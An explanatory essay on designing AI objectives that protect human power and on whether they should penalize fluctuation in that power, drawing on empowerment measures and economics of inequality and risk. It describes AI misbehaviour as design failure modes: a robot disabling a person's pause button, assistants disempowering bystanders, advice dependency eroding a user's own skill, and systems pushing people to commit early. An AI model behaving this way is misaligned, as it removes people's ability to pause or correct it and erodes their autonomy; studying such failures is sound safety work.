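# Penalizing fluctuation in individuals' power over time

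## What does it mean for a person's power to fluctuate?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed giving an AI system the objective of protecting or increasing human power. A person's power, in this sense, is how much they can bring about across the many goals they might have. It rarely stays constant, because people fall ill and recover, lose jobs, finish degrees, or temporarily hand their affairs to someone else. A system with this objective therefore has to rank whole sequences of power levels, and its designers have to decide whether steady power should count for more than fluctuating power with the same average.

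Suppose an AI system can steer a person onto either of two power paths, where a power path is the sequence of that person's power levels, period by period. On the first path, the person has power 5 in both of two periods. On the second, the person has 2 and then 8, which also averages 5. If the system's objective only adds up the levels, both paths total 10 and the system has no reason to pick one over the other. If the objective penalizes fluctuation, the system picks 5, 5, and with a strong enough penalty it would also pick 4.8, 4.8 over 2, 8. The person would then have steadier power but less of it on average, so the penalty needs a justification.

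We can't get one from the numbers alone. The 2 might represent a year of training that makes the 8 possible, or a year in which a landlord or an illness took away most of the person's options. It also matters what the numbers measure.

### The decision problem

The proposals share a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the world is in some state, everyone involved takes an action, and the state and actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An objective assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the designer computes or trains a policy that scores well on it.

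*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a small example in which a simulated person on a grid stands behind a locked door that only a robot can open. The robot is rewarded for the person's ability to reach squares on the grid, but it has no information about which square the person wants to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Fetching the key helps the person only because it lets the robot open the door later. The person's power is low until the door opens and high afterwards, so it rises unevenly even though the outcome is good.

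Heitzig and Potham have the system aim at human power rather than try to work out what people want, because human preferences change, behavior does not fully reveal them, and predictions of them stay uncertain. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) similarly starts from the idea that an assistant can be useful without guessing the person's goal. Its method trains a language model to write the predictable parts of a text, such as boilerplate code, and leave the design decisions to the human. An objective stated in terms of human power also directly addresses the worry that people will gradually lose control to AI systems.

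None of this makes power a safe objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) calls for independent red-teaming of the whole approach and lists manipulating people's beliefs about one another among the possible side effects.

### Two measures of power

The older measure comes from information theory. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed treating an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the received signal. Let the agent perform any sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$, and let $S_{t+n}$ be what it senses $n$ steps later. The mutual information $I(A^n; S_{t+n})$ is the average number of bits that the reading carries about the actions. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all ways of choosing the actions:

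$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

Empowerment is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. In a deterministic world, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can produce and tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues had in mind things like mobility in the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is on average better off, and money, which is useful because it gives people more options.

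The other measure counts goals. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version represents each possible goal $g$ as a set of states in which the goal holds. For a person in state $s$, the capability $C(s,g)$ is the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they were pursuing it, according to the AI system's model of how people behave. The person's power is then

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

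Someone who can choose among $k$ goals and attain any of them for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ makes unreliable options count for less. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses gives the person a half chance at any of four outcomes. Squaring each half chance gives a quarter, and the four quarters add up to 1, so this choice gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

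Both measures describe what a person could do, whether or not they do it. Capability depends on what would happen if the person pursued the goal. Empowerment uses the distribution of actions that carries the most information. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) notes that an empowerment-driven agent does not choose its actions from this distribution.

The measures can still rank two situations in opposite orders. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals, three steps in which to act, and a robot that decides which controls work. Under one robot policy, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches don't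 affect the goals, and the person can attain none of them. Under the other policy, the switches don't work and the person can attain any goal with certainty, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits.

A robot that moved the person from the switchboard to the working controls would cut their empowerment by more than half but let them attain all four goals instead of none. Their power would therefore fall over time on one measure and rise on the other. Since power here means being able to bring things about across many goals, the goal-based measure is more relevant, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

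The logarithmic scale also affects the comparison. Power levels of 2, 5 and 8 bits correspond to 4, 32 and 256 goals that the person can attain for certain. The steady and volatile paths have the same average in bits, but the volatile path averages 130 goals and the steady one 32. People who think of power as the number of open options and find 2, 8 obviously better may be responding to this difference rather than to timing. Measuring power in bits already gives less weight to large gains at the top.

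### How long is a period?

A period is the interval between one reading of a person's power and the next, and its length is partly up to the modeler. If someone's power is 2 every winter and 8 every summer, it fluctuates when measured by half-year but is constant when averaged by year. Both descriptions are correct, but a penalty on fluctuation would apply only to the half-yearly one.

Each reading also depends on its look-ahead, which is how far into the future it counts what the person can do. Klyubin and colleagues look $n$ steps ahead, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only goals that the person can complete within a finite window. A sleeping person can do almost nothing in the next hour but a great deal in the next week, so readings taken every hour show power collapsing each night if the look-ahead is an hour, and changing very little if it is a week.

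A theorem makes this more exact for a related measure. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. This measure counts what a person can achieve from now on, so present power already depends on future control. The paper proves that if an agent can move between two states in a single step, in either direction and with certainty, then the power of the two states differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$, where rewards lie between $b$ and $c$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01.

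A person who steps into a cupboard and is free to step out again therefore loses almost no power on this measure. The guarantee disappears if somebody else holds the key, because the person can no longer let themselves out. A forward-looking measure smooths out harmless dips before any penalty applies, and what remains on the power path is mostly loss that the person cannot quickly undo.

### Four things "fluctuation" can mean

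A person who complains that their power fluctuates may be objecting to unevenness, change, risk or decline. The paths below all average 5 over four periods (the coin toss does so in expectation), and the columns give a simple measure of each of these four features.

| Power path | Unevenness (standard deviation of levels) | Change (total movement) | Risk | Last level minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
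| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2, 2, 8, 8 | 3 | 6 | none | +6 |
| 8, 8, 2, 2 | 3 | 6 | none | −6 |
| 2, 8, 2, 8 | 3 | 18 | none | +6 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 3 | 12 | none | 0 |
| Coin toss: 2, 2, 2, 2 or 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 either way | 0 either way | even odds | 0 either way |

Unevenness over time is how much the levels of power on a path differ from one another. It doesn't depend on their order or on whether the person foresees them. The four middle paths contain the same levels, so they are equally uneven. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 objective has a parameter for aversion to this unevenness, and they point out that its effect does not depend on the order of the levels.

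Change is the rise or fall in power from one period to the next, so it depends on the order of the levels. The path 2, 2, 8, 8 changes once and 2, 8, 2, 8 changes three times, by 6 each time. On a path that is known in advance, uneven levels require some change, but very uneven levels don't require any single change to be large. Power that climbs from 2 to 8 in sixty steps of 0.1 covers the same range as a single jump, yet no step is large enough to upset anyone's plans.

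Risk is uncertainty about which path will occur. In the coin toss, the person's power stays level for all four periods whichever way the coin lands. An objective that penalized only movement within each path would therefore assign the toss no penalty, even though the person may care a great deal about it. The reverse case is a worker who knows that the job is seasonal, whose path is uneven but carries no risk.

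A person's power declines if it ends lower than it began. The path 5, 2, 5 dips but recovers, so it is not a decline. The paths 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8, 8, 2, 2 are equally uneven and have the same total movement, so a penalty on either quantity treats them alike, though most people would see them as very different lives. An objective that discounts later periods even ranks the declining path above the rising one, because its high levels come sooner. Heitzig and Potham mention a separate constraint to address decline, that people's aggregate long-term power must not decrease, but warn that it may leave the AI system with no permissible course of action.

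All four meanings concern how one person's power changes over time, which a population total can hide. If one person's power goes from 2 to 8 while a neighbor's goes from 8 to 2, their combined power is 10 in both periods. Heitzig and Potham's main objective combines people's power within each period, then combines the results across time. Their appendix gives the reverse order, which evaluates each person's power over their lifetime before combining people. An aversion to unevenness applies to an individual's own ups and downs only with the reverse order.

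### Who caused the drop?

The same pattern of change in a person's power can have different causes, which call for different responses. Some drops come from chance, such as an injury or a flood, and others from people, such as an employer who changes shifts at a day's notice. An AI system can also cause a drop, even while it is helping someone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines assistants that raise their user's empowerment in ways that lower a bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of procedurally generated environments.

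People also lower their own power, or seem to. Both measures count what a person could do, so resting doesn't lower measured power as long as the person could get up and act. Delegating a task doesn't either, as long as the person can take it back at short notice. Other choices do lower the measured level for a time, which is a problem for an objective that depends only on levels.

In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, a robot's help gives a person a high level of power, and the person may have a button that pauses the robot. A working button adds one bit of power, but pressing it removes the robot's help and lowers the person's power until they unpause it. The robot decides whether the button works. When both power levels are large, it keeps the button working roughly as long as the chance of a press, multiplied by the number of bits lost during a pause, is less than the one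 bit the button adds. In the paper's simulation, where the person has 100 bits while the robot is active and 90 while it is paused, the chance of a press must be below about 1 in 11 at each step. A robot meant to protect a person's power would therefore disable the button for someone who likes to pause it often, because its objective treats a pause the person wanted the same as a power cut.

But not every drop in power that begins with a choice should be exempt. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. Oberman models this as a growing fraction of behavior that follows the advice, with each use converting a share of the behavior that is still independent. Suppose each month's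 use converts a tenth of that independent behavior and the reliance never fades. After twelve months, about 72 percent of the person's behavior follows the assistant.

Oberman defines the person's power as what they can still guarantee whatever the assistant says. Oberman proves that, when the assistant can recommend anything the person could have done, this guarantee never rises as the fraction grows and can fall. The person agreed to each use but never chose to become unable to find their own way.

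## How does an objective come to prefer steady power to volatile power with the same average?

An objective that only adds up a person's power levels over time gives the same score to the paths (5, 5), (2, 8) and (0, 10). A designer can make the steady path score highest by applying a concave function to each level before adding, which here means a function that keeps rising but flattens out as the level goes up.

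The natural logarithm is a common choice of concave function. It gives ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.22 for the steady path (5, 5) and ln 2 + ln 8 = 2.77 for the volatile path (2, 8). The volatile path scores lower because the drop from 5 to 2 lowers the logarithm by 0.92, while the rise from 5 to 8 raises it by only 0.47. Any strictly concave function likewise scores an uneven path below steady power at the same average.

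The logarithm also always increases, so the objective stays monotonic, meaning that more power in one period, with all else equal, never lowers the value of a path. A system with this objective would not cut the 8 to 2 just to make the path even, because 2, 2 scores lower than 2, 8.

Adding up transformed levels is an assumption, which Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive from several conditions, including one they call independence. Suppose the paths 5, 5 and 2, 8 both continue into a third period with the same level. Independence requires that the ranking of the two paths not depend on whether that third level is 1 or 100. One could dispute this for power, since someone who expects 100 next year may find it easier to tolerate a level of 2 this year. The sum also ignores the order of the levels, except through discounting, so penalizing change itself requires a different kind of objective.

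Discounting changes which paths have the same average. If the second period counts half as much as the first, the path 8, 2 has a weighted average of 6, and a logarithmic objective ranks it slightly above the steady path 5, 5. The examples below weight all periods equally.

### The equivalent steady level

A score of 2.77 means little by itself. It is easier to ask what constant level of power would score the same as the uneven path, which is the path's equivalent steady level. For 2, 8 under the logarithm, the constant level $x$ must satisfy

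$$2\ln x = \ln 2 + \ln 8 = \ln 16,$$

so $x^2 = 16$ and $x = 4$. If the designer uses minus the reciprocal, $-1/x$, which bends more sharply, the condition is

$$-\frac{2}{x} = -\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{8} = -\frac{5}{8},$$

and $x = 3.2$. A system that used the reciprocal would therefore take a steady 3.3 over a path that averages 5.

Economists know this construction from the study of income inequality. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, asked what income, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. His index is the proportional gap between that income and the average. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, Atkinson drew on the literature on risk aversion and based the index on explicit value judgments, which he attributed to a hypothetical independent judge. With periods in place of people, $T$ periods, levels $x_t$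 and average $\bar{x}$, the index is

$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{x}}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the aversion to unevenness. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the logarithmic case, the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces the term after $1/\bar{x}$.

| Function applied to each level | $\varepsilon$ | Score of 5, 5 | Score of 2, 8 | Equivalent steady level of 2, 8 | Atkinson index of 2, 8 |
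|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.5 | 4.47 | 4.24 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| $\ln x$ | 1 | 3.22 | 2.77 | 4 | 0.20 |
| $-1/x$ | 2 | −0.40 | −0.63 | 3.2 | 0.36 |

An index of 0.20 means that the designer would give up a fifth of the person's average power to make it steady. Even weak aversion lowers the equivalent steady level, to about 4.8 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The parameter also sets a rate of exchange between periods. A small gain in a period at level 2 counts $4^\varepsilon$ times as much as the same gain in a period at level 8, which is 4 times under the logarithm and 16 times under the reciprocal. Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate a similar rate between people. With their settings, which correspond to the reciprocal, taking one option from a person with $k$ options is justified only if someone with $2k$ gains at least five, when $k$ is large.

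When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, good periods cannot fully make up for bad ones. Under the reciprocal, a two-period path that begins at 2 is always worth less than a steady 4, however high the second level is. There is no such limit under the logarithm, where a path of 2 then 50 is worth as much as a steady 10.

Designers who agree that steadiness matters can still disagree about which path is steadier. The paths 3, 3, 9 and 2, 6.5, 6.5 both average 5. Under the logarithm, the first is equivalent to a steady level of 4.33 and the second to 4.39, so the second ranks higher. The reciprocal ranks the first higher, at 3.86 to 3.71, because it gives more weight to the single worst period. Atkinson found the same problem when he ranked countries by inequality, since the ranking depended heavily on the value of the parameter in his measure.

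Applying the formula to periods instead of people also changes how the parameter's value has to be justified. If one person has an income of 2 and another has 8, the second person's income doesn't benefit the first, but a person whose power is 2 this year and 8 next year gets both. A designer could therefore be strongly averse to inequality between people and only mildly averse to unevenness within one life, and the formula allows a different parameter for each.

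### "The same average" depends on the scale

Suppose the levels 2 and 8 count the goals that a person can attain for certain. In bits, the base-2 logarithm of that count, they are 1 and 3. Their average is 2 bits, which corresponds to 4 goals. On this scale, the volatile path has the same average as a steady 4, even though the average of the raw counts is 5.

A system that adds up bits would therefore be indifferent between 2, 8 and 4, 4, and would prefer 5, 5 to both. An engineer who measures power in goals would conclude that the system penalizes fluctuation, since it accepts a lower average in exchange for steadiness, while an engineer who measures it in bits would see the same choices as the result of a plain sum with no penalty.

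With any concave function $f$, a designer can likewise relabel each level $x$ as $f(x)$, call the new number "power," and describe the objective as a plain sum. Saying that an objective penalizes fluctuation therefore requires a scale on which equal steps matter equally.

Heitzig and Potham argue for measuring power in bits because power should add up across independent parts of life. Someone who can choose among 4 careers and, separately, among 8 places to live has 4 × 8 = 32 combinations, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Their earlier paper had called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" because a later step in the objective transforms the numbers again.

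The additivity argument applies to combining choices that a person has at the same time, not to comparing one year with another. An objective that sums bits treats going from two options to four as the same gain as going from 128 to 256. The two gains may be equal, but one would have to argue for that from what people do with their options.

That suggests basing the scale instead on how much each level of power is worth to the person while they have it. A second treatment option for an illness may matter far more than a hundredth. If each extra option adds less value than the last, an objective that adds up value over time will favor a steady number of options without a separate penalty for fluctuation. A designer who chose bits because extra options have diminishing value, and then applied a concave function to the bits for the same reason, would be counting that reason twice. The concave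 function needs its own justification, such as the view that a person's bad years deserve priority even after the scale has accounted for how bad they are.

The scale also limits which functions make sense. Atkinson's index doesn't change if every level doubles, which suits counts of goals. Doubling a count adds 1 bit, so on the bit scale, adding the same number of bits to every period should leave the gap between the average and the equivalent steady level unchanged. Heitzig and Potham point out this correspondence for aversion to inequality between people. An exponential function of the bits, $-2^{-b}$, equals minus the reciprocal of the count. A person with one assured goal and no others has 0 bits, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so if Atkinson's logarithm were applied directly to bits, a single such period would make the whole path as bad as having 0 bits forever. With the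 exponential, a path with one period at 0 bits and one at 8 is worth about as much as a steady 1 bit.

### How much is smoothing worth?

The cost of fluctuation has a simple approximation when the swings are small. Let $m$ be the average level, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the levels, and $f$ the concave function. Near the average,

$$f(m+d) \approx f(m) + f'(m)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(m)\,d^2.$$

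Averaged over the periods, the middle term vanishes because deviations above and below $m$ cancel out, which leaves $f(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(m)\sigma^2$. A steady path at the slightly lower level $m - c$ scores about $f(m) - f'(m)\,c$ per period. Setting the two equal and dividing by $m$ gives

$$\frac{c}{m} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{\sigma}{m}\right)^2, \qquad \varepsilon = -\frac{m f''(m)}{f'(m)}.$$

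The share of average power worth giving up for steadiness is approximately half the curvature times the variance, where the variance is divided by the square of the average. For power that is 2 half the time and 8 the other half, the formula gives 0.18 under the logarithm and 0.36 under the reciprocal. Both are close to the exact values, even though the swings are large.

Robert Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, used the same approximation to ask what it would be worth to eliminate all fluctuation in US consumption around its trend. In his model, consumption varies at random around a growing average, and he looks for the percentage increase in consumption that would make a person as well off as if the variation had disappeared. From 1947 to 2001, the standard deviation of consumption around trend was about 3.2 percent.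 With logarithmic utility, the answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.032)^2 \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 0.05 percent of consumption. His original calculation in 1987 came out lower still, at 0.008 percent according to Barlevy (2005). Lucas contrasts the 0.05 percent with his estimate that ending a 10 percent inflation is worth 1 percent of income.

The gain rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Lucas gives a range of 1 to 4 for the values in use, and at 4 the gain is still only 0.2 percent. He also argues against high values. Consumption per person grows by about 2 percent a year, and people who strongly disliked unevenness would want to borrow against future income to consume more now, which would push interest rates well above what we see. With an after-tax return on capital of about 5 percent, he calculates that $\varepsilon$ can be at most 2.5. Designers have no comparable evidence for $\varepsilon$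 when the objective concerns power, because nobody trades next year's power for this year's at a posted price.

The squared term matters more for power than Lucas's number does. Halving a swing cuts its penalty to a quarter, so small fluctuations carry almost no penalty. Under the logarithm, power would have to vary by about 14 percent around its average before removing the variation was worth as much as raising the average by 1 percent. Sacrificing much of a person's power to smooth out minor fluctuations would therefore be a poor trade for an AI system, unless it were extremely averse to unevenness.

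Some economists reached much larger estimates than Lucas by assuming that people dislike risk far more than he assumed. Lucas cites Thomas Tallarini's estimate of 10 percent of consumption, which uses a risk-aversion parameter of about 100, and objects that nobody has found such aversion in people's insurance choices or in the wages of risky occupations. Tallarini's estimate depends on uncertainty, so it has little bearing on power paths that people can foresee.

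### Disasters and uninsured people

A standard deviation of 3.2 percent describes ordinary ups and downs, and two groups of critics argue that Lucas's calculation leaves out the worst ones. Robert Barro and others emphasize rare disasters such as wars and depressions. *Disasters Everywhere* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2024) extends the argument to peacetime recessions in advanced economies since 1870, many of which it describes as "mini-disasters." Jordà, Schularick and Taylor estimate that households would give up 5 to 12 percent of consumption to avoid these events, even with low risk aversion.

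Much of this gain comes from a higher average rather than from steadiness. Jordà and colleagues explain that the disaster component of growth has a negative mean, so removing it raises average consumption as well as smoothing it. The equivalent for power would be protecting a person whose power over four periods is 5, 5, 5, 1 from the drop in the last period. Under the logarithm, that raises the equivalent steady level from 3.34 to 5, but 1 of the 1.66 units gained comes from the higher average, and an objective that only added up power would already count it. Similarly, if an interruption such as a lost year of schooling lowers a person's later power, the plain sum already includes that loss without any penalty on fluctuation.

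The disaster argument carries over in one respect, because the approximation fails for rare, deep drops even when the average stays the same. Suppose power is 5.25 in nineteen periods and 0.25 in one. The average is 5 and the variance is small, so the formula puts the loss from unevenness at 2.4 percent under the logarithm and 4.8 percent under the reciprocal. The exact losses are 9.8 and 47.5 percent. For drops like this, the loss depends heavily on the choice of function, and the variance is a poor guide to it. A month in detention or a week locked out of every account could cause such a drop.

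The other group of critics objects to averaging over people. If five people in a hundred lose 60 percent of their consumption, the average falls by only 3 percent, about the size of the fluctuations Lucas measured. Lucas takes the objection seriously and reports a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith in which households can't insure themselves against unemployment. Removing the business cycle in that model is worth about 0.1 percent of consumption on average, but 4 percent to unemployed people with little wealth, while many middle-wealth households lose. Krusell, Mukoyama and colleagues later separated long-term from short-term unemployment in *Revisiting the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (2009), and found a larger average gain of as much as 1 percent and a gain of around 30 percent for the long-term unemployed. *The Welfare Cost of Business Cycles Revisited* (2000) also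 estimated costs about ten times those Lucas found in 1987, mainly because the risks that individual workers face grow in bad times.

This objection applies to power at least as strongly. People can save money in good years and spend it in bad ones, so their consumption fluctuates less than their income. But they can't save good health or freedom of movement for later, and insurance against losing either usually pays money, which restores only part of what they could do before. We would have to measure how much individuals' power fluctuates, because we can't infer it from the consumption estimates.

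In one version of Krusell and Smith's experiment, which compares the economy's long-run state with and without business cycles, removing the cycles makes people worse off. Households that face less risk save less, and average consumption falls. If an AI system kept people's power steady, they might likewise stop building up savings, skills and friendships as reserves. Their average power could then fall, and a designer who had assumed it would stay the same would overestimate the benefit of smoothing.

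Existing protections bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *Welfare Costs of Business Cycles and the Extent of Stabilization Policies*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, proves within its model that the total cost of economic fluctuations equals the benefit of existing policies plus the cost of the remaining fluctuations. Lucas's data come from an economy with central banking and unemployment insurance, so they reflect only the remaining cost. Sick pay, tenancy law and relatives with a spare room similarly smooth people's power. If a designer found that most people's power was fairly steady and dropped the aversion to unevenness as unnecessary, the system would have no reason to preserve these protections except for whatever they add to average power.

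## How can dislike of unevenness over time be separated from dislike of risk?

The concave function that makes steady power score higher than fluctuating power also makes certain power score higher than a gamble. Suppose the function is the logarithm and a fair coin decides whether a person's power in a single period will be 2 or 8. The expected logarithm is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 8 = ln 4, so the gamble scores the same as a certain 4. A path with power 2 in one period and 8 in the next scores the same as a steady 4, because the objective averages the same two logarithms over periods instead of over the coin's results.

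Economists call this kind of objective discounted expected utility. It applies one function to the level in each period, adds up the results with any discounting, and takes the expected value. The curvature of that function, $\varepsilon$, therefore sets both the aversion to unevenness and the aversion to risk. If a designer raises $\varepsilon$ so that an AI system smooths out foreseeable dips, the system also becomes more reluctant to take chances with a person's power.

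One person will certainly have power 2 and then 8, in two equally weighted periods. A second person's power depends on a coin tossed at the start, which gives either 2 in both periods or 8 in both. The certain path scores ln 2 + ln 8. The toss has an expected score of ½(2 ln 2) + ½(2 ln 8), which is the same, and the two would also be equal with any other function in place of the logarithm. Yet the first person knows their bad period will end, while the second may be stuck at 2 in both periods.

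Measuring power in bits instead of goals doesn't affect this comparison, although it did affect which paths had "the same average." If an objective ranks the certain path above the toss, it still does after we relabel every level. We can therefore use the comparison to test whether an objective is more averse to risk or to unevenness without first deciding how to measure power.

Climate economists want two parameters for a similar reason. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that carbon emissions affect the whole distribution of future consumption as well as its average. If climate damage could lead to very low consumption, higher risk aversion raises the estimated cost of emissions. A model with one parameter can't raise risk aversion without also changing how it trades off present and future consumption.

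### Two parameters instead of one

One way to separate the two dislikes is to deal with risk first and time second. For each period, the designer replaces the person's uncertain power with its certainty equivalent, the certain level that the objective ranks equal to the gamble, and then applies the aversion to unevenness to the path of certainty equivalents. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, trace this method to work by Selden and Stux in 1978.

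The method can lead a system to choose a plan that it would later abandon. Suppose an objective has logarithmic aversion to unevenness and no risk aversion, and a coin flip gives a person either 2 then 8, or 8 then 2. In each period, the person has an even chance of 2 or 8, so both certainty equivalents are 5 and the prospect is worth a steady 5. The system would therefore choose it over a steady 4.5. But whichever way the coin lands, the person then has a known path worth only 4, and the system would switch to the steady 4.5 if it still could. Economists call such an objective time-inconsistent, because a plan that ranks highest today may not rank highest when it is time to carry it out.

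Kreps and Porteus, also in 1978, avoided this by working backward from the last period. At each step, their method combines the present level with the certainty equivalent of everything that follows. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed a class of such objectives that disentangles attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, and Weil proposed a closely related form at about the same time. With power $x_t$ in place of consumption, the version in common use is

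$$U_t = \left[(1-\beta)\,x_t^{\,1-\varepsilon} + \beta\,\mu_t^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right]^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}, \qquad \mu_t = \left(\mathbb{E}_t\, U_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $U_t$ is the value of the person's prospects from period $t$ onward, expressed as an equivalent steady level. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts relative to the present. The term $\mu_t$ is the certainty equivalent of the value from the next period onward, given the information available to the system at time $t$.

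The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the aversion to unevenness from the previous section, and $\gamma$ is the aversion to risk. Finance papers usually report the inverse of $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing someone is to accept less in one period for more in another. When $\gamma = \varepsilon$, the recursion ranks prospects exactly as discounted expected utility does. When either parameter equals 1, a geometric mean replaces the corresponding formula.

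For two equally weighted periods, $\beta = ½$ and the value in the last period is the power level. If a coin lands before the first period, the system calculates the value of each possible path and then takes the certainty equivalent of those values.

With logarithmic aversion to unevenness and no risk aversion ($\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0$), the certain path 2, 8 is worth $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$, while the toss between 2, 2 and 8, 8 is worth the average of 2 and 8, which is 5. With the two attitudes swapped ($\varepsilon = 0$, $\gamma = 1$), the certain path is worth 5 and the toss 4. The two options no longer tie, and the designer can choose which ranks higher by setting $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$.

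### Why the date of the toss matters

The separation has a side effect. Suppose a separate fair coin sets the person's power at 2 or 8 in each of two periods, so that the paths (2, 2), (2, 8), (8, 2) and (8, 8) are equally likely. Under the objective that penalizes only unevenness, these paths are worth 2, 4, 4 and 8. If both coins land at the start, the prospect is worth the average of these values, 4.5.

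Suppose instead that the second coin is tossed only after the first period. During the first period, the second period has a certainty equivalent of 5, because the objective is risk-neutral. The person's prospects are worth $\sqrt{2 \times 5} = 3.16$ if the first coin gave 2 and $\sqrt{8 \times 5} = 6.32$ if it gave 8, for an average of 4.74. The later toss is worth more, even though the person's possible power levels and their probabilities are the same as before.

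The table gives the equivalent steady level of each prospect. All single tosses happen at the start.

| Objective | Certain 2, 8 | One toss: 2, 2 or 8, 8 | One toss: 2, 8 or 8, 2 | Separate tosses, both at the start | Separate tosses, second one later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal aversion to both ($\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 1$) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Averse only to unevenness ($\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0$) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.74 |
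| Averse only to risk ($\varepsilon = 0$, $\gamma = 1$) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.24 |
| Averse to both, more to risk ($\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 2$) | 4 | 3.2 | 4 | 3.56 | 3.37 |

*How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) gives the general rule that, under the recursion, a person prefers uncertainty to be resolved early when $\gamma$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, and late when it is smaller.

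An AI system with such an objective would give up some of people's power to change when their futures are settled. Suppose someone's residence permit comes up for renewal next year, and an official offers to decide today with the same odds. If the permit worked like the second coin, a system averse only to risk would give up to 5.1 percent of the person's power in both periods to get the early decision, even if the person couldn't act on it. A system averse only to unevenness would give up to the same percentage to delay the decision.

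This is more troubling when the uncertainty comes from people's own undecided choices. In the standard model of sequential decisions, the system can predict a person's choices only as probabilities, so if someone hasn't decided whether to leave a job, their future power is uncertain. The recursion treats that uncertainty the same as a coin toss. If $\gamma$ is well above $\varepsilon$, the system would have a reason to get the person to commit early.

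Early news can also be useful. A tenant who learns in January that the lease ends in June has five months to look for another flat. Epstein and colleagues exclude this kind of benefit by considering uncertainty about consumption, after any planning, rather than about income. A designer can't exclude it as easily for power. Under a forward-looking measure, the tenant's power is already higher in January because they can plan, so an objective that also rewarded early resolution would count part of that benefit twice.

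### One lifelong toss or many small ones

The table also shows how each objective responds when one outcome has both bad periods and the other has both good ones. Under the objective averse only to risk, the toss between 2, 2 and 8, 8 has a value of 4, but the toss between 2, 8 and 8, 2 has a value of 5. Both tosses give the person an even chance of 2 or 8 in each period, but a bad first period guarantees a bad second period in the first toss and a good one in the second.

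Economists call a preference for the offsetting toss "correlation aversion". In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) credit Richard (1975) with the main formal results. Richard stated them for several kinds of good at once, and they apply to time if each date is treated as a separate good.

Bommier showed in 2007 how correlation aversion relates to the other two attitudes. Consider an objective that takes the expected value of some function of the whole path. For two equally weighted periods that both have level $x$, his formula reduces to

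$$R = \varepsilon + \rho\,x,$$

where $R$ is the aversion to a gamble confined to one period and $\rho$ is the coefficient of correlation aversion. The coefficient is positive when extra power in one period adds less value the more power the person has in the other. An additive objective has $\rho = 0$, so its aversion to risk has to equal its aversion to unevenness.

Setting $\rho = 0$ is a substantive assumption. Van den Heuvel (2008) points out in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices* that an additive objective ignores how risk is distributed over time, even though people may plausibly find a persistent shock worse than several unrelated ones. For power, a persistent shock might be a disability or a criminal record, while one of several unrelated shocks might be a week without a car.

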